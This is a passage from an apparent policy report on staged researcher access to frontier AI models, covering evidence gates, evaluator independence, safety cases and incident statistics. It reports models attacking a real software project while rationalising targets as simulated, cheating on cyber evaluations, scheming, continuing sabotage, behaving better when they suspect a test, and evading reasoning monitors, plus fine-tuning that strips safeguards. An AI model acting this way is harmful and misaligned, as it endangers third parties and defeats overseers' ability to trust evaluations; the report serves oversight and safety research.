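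Governments can exclude people too. In 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a technique for bypassing the safeguards had prompted the controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. Under such restrictions, a foreign evaluator could have to wait despite having excellent qualifications and security.

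Some exclusion is justified, but each requirement should reduce a risk at the tier where it applies. It makes sense to require good computer security of anyone who will handle activations, but requiring a list of publications before someone may send ordinary queries doesn't make anybody safer. If a small laboratory can't afford the necessary security, the developer can often lend it a secure environment instead of turning it away.

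Legal safe harbours would help critics who test models without an invitation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Measure 3.5 of the Code similarly bars signatories from retaliating against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing private data or endangering public safety. Signatories also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

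The Code's protection appears to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted under Measure 3.5, so it may not protect a rejected critic who tests the public product. Even a broader safe harbour would only protect researchers' use of the access they already have, and wouldn't give them a helpful-only model or a view of the activations.

An independent body could take over part of the selection. A European think tank called interface recommends that the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models, accredit evaluators. Developers could then choose from a list they hadn't written. Accreditation would help ensure that evaluators are competent and secure, but a developer could still pick the evaluators friendliest to it.

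A review board could go further and decide individual applications. The developer would supply the security requirements for each tier, and the board would judge applicants against them, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. The developer could still block an applicant on security grounds, but it would have to explain why to the board in writing.

Such a board would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous request, and its funding shouldn't depend on pleasing one company. It would be slow, which matters when the whole testing window lasts a week. A developer could avoid most of the delay by having the board approve a pool of evaluators in advance. The board, rather than the company, could then choose some of the evaluators who get access first.

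## Setting the evidence required at each gate

The first evaluators' findings can only help with a gate if the developer has already said which findings would open it and which would keep it closed. Otherwise the developer can explain almost any result away. A defensible criterion passes four tests:

1. The developer states it before the results are in.
2. It concerns what the next tier lets people do.
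3. A realistic result could fail it.
4. Someone who gains nothing from a pass checks the result.

"We will open fine-tuning once we are confident it is safe" fails the third test, because no result would contradict it. "We will open fine-tuning if no fine-tuned version completes more than 4 of 40 hacking tasks" passes, because one version completing five would violate it. Kembery and Reed want companies to publish evaluation protocols with defined significance levels, and to define their terms clearly enough that outside watchdogs can tell when a company hasn't followed its own procedure.

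When a criterion is stated early, a developer that knows the exact tests can train the model to pass them. Fixing only the pass mark in advance, and letting the checker choose the attacks and keep them private, reduces this risk. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors should also be able to define the criteria.

It is hard to find a checker with no stake in the result. The developer has one, as does any evaluator who hopes for repeat work. Researchers waiting for access want the model to pass, and a rival developer might gain if it fails. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor.

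### What each kind of evidence can support

The most useful finding is that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If a model can't plan a cyberattack, it matters much less who uses it or whether its filters work. But evaluators can only report that they didn't find the ability, so the value of this evidence depends on how hard they tried to draw it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better techniques may later reveal more. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. An inconclusive result should likewise leave a gate closed.

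Evaluators also need to check how the model got its score, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without having the skill being tested. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

If the model does have the ability, the developer can try to show that its safeguards hold. This can justify opening a tier where users can't change the safeguards, such as ordinary query access. The case is weaker when the safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test in July. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the project's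 maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore test the monitor on cases where the model gives a plausible but false excuse.

A secure research environment can justify giving researchers access to a dangerous model with no safeguards. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The best evidence of security comes from a serious attempt to break in or out, because a written description only records what the staff intended. In the tests at Irregular, for example, the prompt described an environment with no internet access, but the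 connection was open. This evidence applies only to the environment tested, so it can't justify remote work from a different one or handing over the weights.

A record of no incidents at earlier tiers shows that the controls have worked so far, provided someone searched properly for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed three incidents in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe. A developer that cites a clean record should therefore say what it searched and how. Even a thorough search covers only what people could do at that tier, and how long the record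 needs to be is a separate statistical question.

Finally, a developer can argue that a tier adds little risk beyond that already posed by existing tools. This argument can justify opening the tier without proof that the model is harmless, but only for the harms the developer has compared.

### Why results don't carry over to deeper tiers

If a model refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful requests through an API, that is useful evidence about the safety of that kind of access, but little evidence about the safety of letting people fine-tune the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites several studies that show why. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API. Yang and colleagues did the same to open models using roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, so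 a well-meaning researcher could weaken them by accident.

Removing dangerous material from the training data may have the same limitation. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this safeguard worked well in open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

A model's answers to questions are also a poor guide to what it does during a long task with tools. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the real project. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

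After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A gate that opens access to tools therefore needs evidence from tasks with tools.

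Evidence that a model lacks an ability carries over better from deeper access to shallower access than the reverse. If determined fine-tuning can't get a model to do something, prompts probably can't either. A developer can therefore save work by running its ability tests at the deepest level of access it is considering.

### Three gates for a fictional model

The invented model in the access matrix, here called Heron, completed 2 of 40 hacking tasks with its filters on and 30 after a little fine-tuning. In this example, similar models already on the market complete 2 to 4. The developer is considering three kinds of access for university researchers and might set the following gates. The numbers are illustrative.

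| Gate | Pass | Fail | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries, with filters on | After 20 business days of attacks on the filters, Heron completes at most 4 of the 40 tasks | Heron completes 8 or more | A government AI safety institute |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Testers submit 200 disguised hacking datasets, and no resulting model completes more than 4 tasks | Any resulting model completes 8 or more | An evaluator chosen and paid by an independent review board |
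| Activations through a remote interface | Testers with a researcher's login make 20 attempts to copy weights or exceed the download cap; all fail, and the host detects each within an hour | Any attempt succeeds, or the host takes more than a day to detect one | A security-testing firm that does no other work for the developer |

If a result falls between the pass and fail conditions, the gate stays closed while the developer fixes the weakness. The checker then repeats the test with new attacks or datasets, so the developer can't pass by addressing only the old ones.

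The fine-tuning gate tests whether the service rejects dangerous training data, which is the safeguard that remains at this tier. Heron's refusals don't count as evidence here, because a researcher could train them away. The evaluator should also submit harmless data, since a service that rejected everything would otherwise pass.

The activations gate tests the host's security because the main new risk is that someone copies the model. Researchers could also use activations to find attacks on Heron's filters, so the developer should try this itself and block what it finds before opening the gate. A group doesn't need to pass the fine-tuning gate first, since access to activations is a separate branch. None of these gates covers internet access, which needs its own approval.

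### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises with the models' cyber filters off. Each model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts to solve the exercise. The researchers measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

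| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
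| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A gate based only on the score would pass both GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, which scored 0%. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 had a better reason for stopping, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

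According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because of awareness of the test. The training explanation reflects better on the developer, which is a good reason to have someone else judge it.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% score may overstate how often it would attack a real target, because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks were still outside the scope of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its environment is simulated. In July, Mythos 5 had said that real people were simulated. At a gate, a bad result should therefore count in full even if the model suspected a test, while a good result should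 count for less in that case.

It is hard to measure how far suspicion has affected a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of studying evaluation awareness in open models and found that the measures were barely correlated. In the same paper, changing the activations associated with evaluation awareness in a 32-billion-parameter model could make it voice suspicion two to three times as often, which suggests that those activations help to cause it.

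The kind of test the model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links suspecting a capability test to compliance. A model that thinks its skills are being tested may help with a harmful task that it would refuse if it suspected a safety test. The paper recommends reporting what models think the test is for instead of a single awareness rate.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test setting that none of the models they tested could reliably tell apart from real use. But a model might also behave well for reasons other than noticing the test. UK AISI did not find any of the three Claude models sabotaging safety research, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

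Evaluation awareness most weakens evidence about how a model tends to behave. It weakens tests of ability somewhat less, because fine-tuning can often recover performance that a model is holding back. A test in which people try to steal the weights doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Where a developer has a choice, it should base a gate on what the model can do and what the environment allows, and use good behaviour only as supporting evidence.

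### When evidence expires

Even good evidence applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, and then compared it with the version Anthropic released in 2025. The released version schemed half as often when the prompt gave it no particular goal, but its rate of scheming did not change significantly when the prompt strongly pushed a goal. Apollo had recommended against deploying the early version and remains unsure whether this was overly cautious. Bad results can go out of date as well as good ones, so a developer that improves a model should be able to ask for a new test.

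A new version can also be less safe than the last. In the simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. A developer that had opened a gate because of GPT-5.5's result would have had little reason to assume that the result still held for either successor.

New methods can overturn a result even when the model stays the same. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any earlier claim that a model's filters held was based on weaker attacks. AISI also changed its sabotage tests, and in April it reported results from giving models the chance to continue a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI's earlier study had found no sabotage,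 but both the models and the methods were different, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which change mattered.

New tools can also weaken the case for a restriction. In October, AISI tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, controlling access to the original tools provides less protection than it used to.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. For Heron's fine-tuning gate, the result might lapse when:

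- the developer releases a new version of Heron or changes the fine-tuning service;
- researchers publish an attack that works on similar services;
- the developer gives fine-tuned models new tools or connections;
- six months have passed since the test.

The date is a backstop for changes nobody noticed. It shouldn't be the only trigger, because an attack published a week after the test could make the result worthless.

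OpenAI's framework uses some of the same ideas. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. Every six months, it also decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. These exceptions would not suit a research gate, because a new jailbreak can make access much riskier without changing the model's capabilities, and researchers may keep using an old model long after its successor comes out. OpenAI does allow lighter tests whenever it has reason to think a model's risks have changed, which could cover a new jailbreak.

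### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases to combine different kinds of evidence in one structured argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming.

For a gate, the safety case begins with the claim that the developer needs to establish, then breaks it down into smaller claims that people can test. Heron's developer might claim that ten university groups can fine-tune the model without giving anyone much more help with hacking than they could get elsewhere. This would depend on several claims:

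- The service rejects hacking data, even when someone disguises it. The evidence is the test with 200 datasets.
- If a dangerous version gets through, the developer finds and deletes it before anyone can make much use of it. Testers can check this by planting one.
- A fine-tuned model can't reach outside systems. Testers can check this by trying to connect from inside the environment.
- Outsiders can't use the researchers' accounts. Testers can check this by trying to steal or reuse login details.

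Writing the argument out shows where it is weak. Heron clearly has the dangerous ability, so the developer can't fall back on claiming that the model is harmless. Finding and deleting dangerous versions backs up the data filter only if the two fail in different ways. If the same classifier checks both the training data and the finished model, one good disguise might get past both checks. The network and account claims have no backup here, so if either fails, the gate should stay closed.

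A safety case can also show which claims outsiders have enough access to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about the risk of their models subverting them: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and someone would detect subversive reasoning. A researcher who can query the model can help test for the tendency, but checking what happened during training or inside the company requires records that none of the six tiers includes.

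A well-structured safety argument can still rest on poor tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The developer also chooses which claims to include and may leave out an awkward one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. The checker should also be free to add a claim the developer has left out, and to keep the gate closed until there is evidence for it.

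### What developers' frameworks say about research access

Kembery and Reed reviewed developers' safety frameworks in 2024 and found that Anthropic's called for a tiered access system, but that no other had a procedure for deciding who should get which kind of access.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its duties under California law and the EU's Code of Practice, has no gates for outside researchers. Its risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. They help OpenAI decide whether to deploy a model and with what safeguards. They don't distinguish between a researcher who sends queries and one who fine-tunes the model or reads its activations.

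Parts of the framework would transfer well to research access. OpenAI decides in advance which test results indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and it records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop applying. However, the final judgement is "holistic", which makes it harder for an outsider to say that a model has failed. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek input from independent evaluators but doesn't have to. Only authorised personnel may use interfaces to the parameters of unreleased models, and the framework doesn't explain how an outside researcher could become authorised.

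OpenAI has since proposed stricter requirements for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers training decisions, so neither document specifies what evidence an interpretability laboratory would have to show to study a model's activations, or who would check it.

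## Working out how much incident-free use is enough

Suppose researchers have completed 300 projects at one tier without an incident, and the developer expects 5,000 projects at the next. The simplest estimate of the incident rate, zero, is too optimistic, because even if one project in a thousand caused an incident, all 300 projects would be clean about 74% of the time. The developer needs to know how high the rate could be before a clean record of this length would be surprising.

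### The rule of three

Let *r* be the chance that a project causes an incident. If it is the same for every project, and no project affects another, the chance that *n* projects are all clean is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians find the value of *r* that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. This value of *r* is the 95% upper bound on the incident rate, and the approximation 3/*n* is called the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this long would be free of incidents less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, but we can't tell from the record alone.

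| Clean projects | Upper bound on the rate | Expected incidents in 5,000 projects at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | About 1,300 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 290 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 |

After 300 clean projects, there could therefore be 50 incidents in the next tier. To bring that down to one expected incident, the developer would need 15,000 clean projects, three times as many as it plans to allow in that tier. At 300 projects a year, this would take 50 years.

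### Incidents that nobody notices

The calculation assumes that someone notices every incident. If the developer notices only 30% of them, the 1% bound applies only to noticed incidents, and the bound on all incidents is 1% divided by 0.3, or about 3.3%. There could then be around 166 incidents in the next 5,000 projects, and the developer would miss more than 100 of them. The developer would need about 50,000 projects with no noticed incidents to bring the expected total down to one.

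A record can also look clean because nobody has searched it. For example, Anthropic searched its past tests for break-ins after publicity about an OpenAI model hacking into Hugging Face (Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*).

A developer can estimate its detection rate by planting harmless imitations of incidents and counting how many its staff find. It should plant many, because a small number gives an imprecise estimate. If staff find 6 out of 20, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 14%. Using 14% would raise the bound after 300 projects to about 7%.

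### When past projects are a poor guide

The formula treats 300 projects as 300 independent chances for an incident. But if ten laboratories each run 30 projects on their own computers, one laboratory's good security may explain all 30 of its clean results. In the extreme case, where each laboratory's projects all succeed or fail together, the developer has only ten independent observations and the bound is 26%. Incidents cluster too, as the break-ins from Irregular's test environment did. A developer should therefore count laboratories and test environments as well as projects.

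Later entrants may also differ from earlier ones, especially if the developer admitted the most secure groups first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. Summer driving is a poor guide to safety in winter, and a single test car can't cover every region where a future fleet will operate. A developer could reduce this problem by including some randomly chosen ordinary applicants in the trial, with extra supervision.

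The model also has to stay the same. In AISI's July test, nearly all the runs that went out of bounds used Mythos 5, so a good record with the other six models would have been a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave. Bishop and colleagues suggest that evidence from an earlier version can still count if the developer convincingly shows that the changes did not make the system less safe.

A deeper tier also lets researchers do things they couldn't do before, and only projects that could have caused a particular kind of incident count towards *n* for that kind. If 20 of the 300 projects had internet access, the bound on the rate of accidents involving the internet is 14%. If none of them involved fine-tuning, the record provides no bound on the rate of leaks of fine-tuned models.

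The unit of use matters for similar reasons. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measures self-driving incidents per million miles, so that a larger fleet doesn't look more dangerous because it drives further. A "project" could be an afternoon of queries or 100,000 runs of an AI agent. Anthropic's first review found about one serious incident per 23,500 test runs. At that rate, a project with 300 runs would have no serious incidents about 99% of the time, while one with 100,000 runs would probably have several.

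### Checking the record more than once

The 5% in the formula applies to a single check after a number of projects fixed in advance. A developer will probably look at the record every month and may restart the count after an incident. Suppose the true incident rate is 1% and the developer opens the next tier after any 300 clean projects in a row. The first attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of the first ten succeeds is 40%. With enough attempts, the tier will eventually pass without becoming any safer.

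Allowing a few incidents in a longer record causes a similar problem. The developer might pass the tier if it has no incidents in 300 projects, at most one in 473 or at most two in 628. A tier with a 1% incident rate would wrongly pass any single check about 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the three about 9% of the time.

Sequential testing allows for repeated checks. One version, the sequential probability ratio test, compares an acceptable rate *r*<sub>0</sub> with an unacceptable rate *r*<sub>1</sub>. After *c* clean projects and *x* projects with incidents, the developer calculates how much better the acceptable rate explains the record:

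$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-r_0}{1-r_1}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{r_0}{r_1}\right)^{x}$$

Suppose the acceptable incident rate is 0.1% per project and the unacceptable rate is 1%. Each clean project then raises the ratio Λ by about 0.9%, and each incident divides it by ten. The developer opens the gate if Λ reaches 20, rejects the tier if it falls to 1/20, and otherwise continues the trial. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that Λ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks.

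Being able to check at any time only slightly raises the number of incident-free projects needed to open the next stage, from 300 to 332. One incident adds about 254 incident-free projects to the requirement. Two early incidents, say at projects 100 and 150, end the trial.

After a failed trial, the developer may fix the problem and start again. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass below 5%, it can raise the threshold to 40 for the first attempt and double it for each later attempt. Passing without incidents then takes 408 projects on the first attempt and 485 on the second. These thresholds don't correct for missed incidents or for projects that are too similar.

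### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Engineers who build safety-critical software ran into this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They ask what someone with no prior opinion about a system should conclude after watching it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is:

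$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, after 300 research projects without an incident, there is only a 6% chance that the next 5,000 will all be free of incidents.

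Any further confidence has to come from what people knew before the test, and a good track record with earlier products adds only a limited amount. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if nothing else is known about a method, its chance of working next time, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a developer that had safely opened the same tier on five earlier models would have a 6 in 7 chance of success with the sixth. That estimate relies on the favorable assumption that the sixth model resembles the others.

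Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A developer that has fixed the causes of the first few incidents should therefore be cautious about assuming that the tier is safe.

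Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concludes that the basic limit still holds. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but the results now depend more on whether the test equipment detects failures. The paper also suggests that society could accept a less demanding safety target early in a system's life. Society should treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and not overstate what the evidence proves.

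The rule of three also applies to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as those drivers. According to Strigini, 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Waymo's software changed over that period.

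### Using a clean record to plan the next stage

Bishop and colleagues ask a more practical question: how much further use can a clean record justify? They call this amount the confidence horizon. It depends on how confident the developer was, before the trial, that the system had no fault that could cause an incident. Their method assumes the worst about everything else the developer doesn't know.

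The table applies their results to 300 clean projects, for a developer that wants 95% confidence that the next stage will have no incidents.

| Confidence before the trial that no such fault exists | Further projects justified |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 60 |
| 72% | 150 |
| 82% | 300 |
| 90% | 900 |
| 92% | 1,500 |

The developer would have to start out about 94% confident to justify 5,000 more projects at once, so the trial would add almost nothing. If the developer started out 82% confident, it could double the total number of projects at each stage, from 300 to 600, then 1,200, and pass 5,000 on the fifth doubling. Working in stages lets the developer stop after the first incident instead of discovering 50 at the end, though it doesn't make an incident less likely over the whole period.

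The horizon also runs out sooner when use is growing. In one example, an incident-free year justifies five more years of operation for a fixed fleet of cars, but would justify only about a year and a half if the fleet were growing steadily. A developer that plans to admit more researchers each month should therefore measure its horizon in projects rather than months.

A single incident destroys all the confidence the method has built up, so the method suits the start of a trial but not a large programme where a few incidents are inevitable. It also relies on initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and it is hard to justify much of that for a complex machine-learning system. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence more plausible for simple, well-tested safety mechanisms. A cap on how much data can leave a server might qualify, but a filter that has to recognise every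 disguised request for help with hacking would not.

### What waiting costs

A longer trial delays research that might make the model safer, and some harms may become apparent only through use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that regulators' ability to learn about harms from real-world use generally favours faster adoption. The argument is strongest for harms that the developer can notice and undo.

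Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, examines a different reason for waiting, to give defenders a head start. Gans models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A policymaker decides how long the bank has exclusive access to an AI model that helps with the search, and how much of the cost of a breach the bank must pay.

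The exclusive window gives the bank time to remove flaws before the attacker can use the AI model, and liability gives it a reason to do so. But making the bank pay the full cost isn't always best, because an attacker who expects more repairs hurries to attack before they happen, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window reduces this problem because the attacker is shut out while the bank works. If the window is long enough, full liability is best in the main case Gans studies, where the bank starts with few flaws exposed.

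A longer window also delays everyone else's access. Whether it is best to withhold the AI model, stage access or release it immediately depends on how the drawbacks and benefits compare. Intuitively, immediate release makes sense when broad access is very valuable and a head start would prevent little harm, and withholding makes sense when the reverse is true. Staging is best in between, when the bank can make enough repairs during the window to justify the delay. Greater benefits from broad access favour a shorter window and weaker liability. If the AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staging is best in more cases, though the window may not need to be longer.

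Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make a stronger case for staging. Their game adds the AI developer as a player that chooses when the attacker and the defender each get a new model. The defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only needs a working exploit. If both get a better model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Across the range of capabilities they tested, giving the model to the defender first does better than either immediate release or withholding. However, they estimated those capabilities by polling a panel of language models, so the result is better evidence that a head start helps the defender than of how long it should be.

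Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a real window of this kind. It gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before its public release, according to Landolt and colleagues. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out that independent researchers who hunt for software flaws on bug bounty platforms did not get access and had to work with much weaker tools. Just Security reports that at least one unauthorised group reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and argues that restricting release "only buys time" because rivals will develop similar models.

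These models are useful for deciding how long defenders should have a dangerous tool to themselves, but less useful for deciding when researchers should get deeper access. The bank in Gans's model learns about flaws in its own software, whereas a research trial should produce evidence about the AI model. Neither player is a scientist whose findings could change the decision to release the AI model. The break-ins are deliberate attacks, so Gans's model can't help a developer estimate how often an AI agent will reach a real system by accident. A developer that borrows the idea of a window should write down what it expects to learn or repair during the wait, and shorten the wait if that work finishes early.

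### Where a clean record helps

Whether a clean record is useful depends on how many incidents the developer could tolerate and how many it would notice. The following figures are illustrative and again assume a tier with 5,000 projects.

| Harm | Most the developer will accept | Share noticed | Clean projects needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A researcher shares a login with a colleague | 50 cases | 80% | About 370 |
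| A test reaches an outside system | 1 case | 30% | About 50,000 |
| Someone copies the weights | A 1 in 1,000 chance of a single case | 50% | About 30 million |

A few hundred projects can give good evidence about minor, fairly common problems that the developer can detect and correct, such as shared logins, careless handling of data or a filter that often fails. For accidents involving outside systems, a clean record isn't enough on its own to justify deeper access, but it can reassure a developer that already has other evidence, such as a successful attempt to contain the model under close supervision.

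No research programme will be large enough for incident-free use to rule out theft of the model, so the developer has to test its security directly and limit what an intruder could take. Incident-free use also can't rule out a serious attack planned with the model's help, because the attack may happen far from the developer's servers and never appear in its records. If the next step is to release the weights, a clean record under hosted access is little evidence that release would be safe, since people who download the weights will work without the controls that helped keep the record clean.

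## Releasing the weights, the step that cannot be undone

A developer can close any other access tier after opening it. After publishing the weights, it can take down its own download page, but anyone who already has the file can keep it and share it.

Publishing the weights also ends monitoring. The developer can't see what people ask a downloaded model to do, so it can't count incidents or apply the rule of three. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside the model. For one version of Llama 2, this cost under $200 of computing time, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Most abusers wouldn't need to do this themselves. One skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to run, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

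Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them if someone later discovers a danger. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then opened an API, and published the weights last. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a new finding that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. This is dangerous because software makers sometimes publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users. If a hosted model did this, its developer could add a filter. With the weights already public, the main remedy is for software makers to deliver their fixes faster.

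### A few copies under contract

A developer that gives the weights to a few institutions under contract, instead of letting anyone download them, can require each institution to keep the file on secure machines, report any breach and delete the file on request. The developer can then recall the model from every institution that keeps to the contract, but a breach at the least secure one could still leak the weights.

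The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed how sharing weights only with approved researchers can fail. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. The non-commercial licence bound the people who accepted it, but it gave Meta no practical way to get the files back from everyone else.

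The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *q* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% for 5 recipients, 39% for 50 and over 99% for 500. After a single leak, the file can spread without limit.

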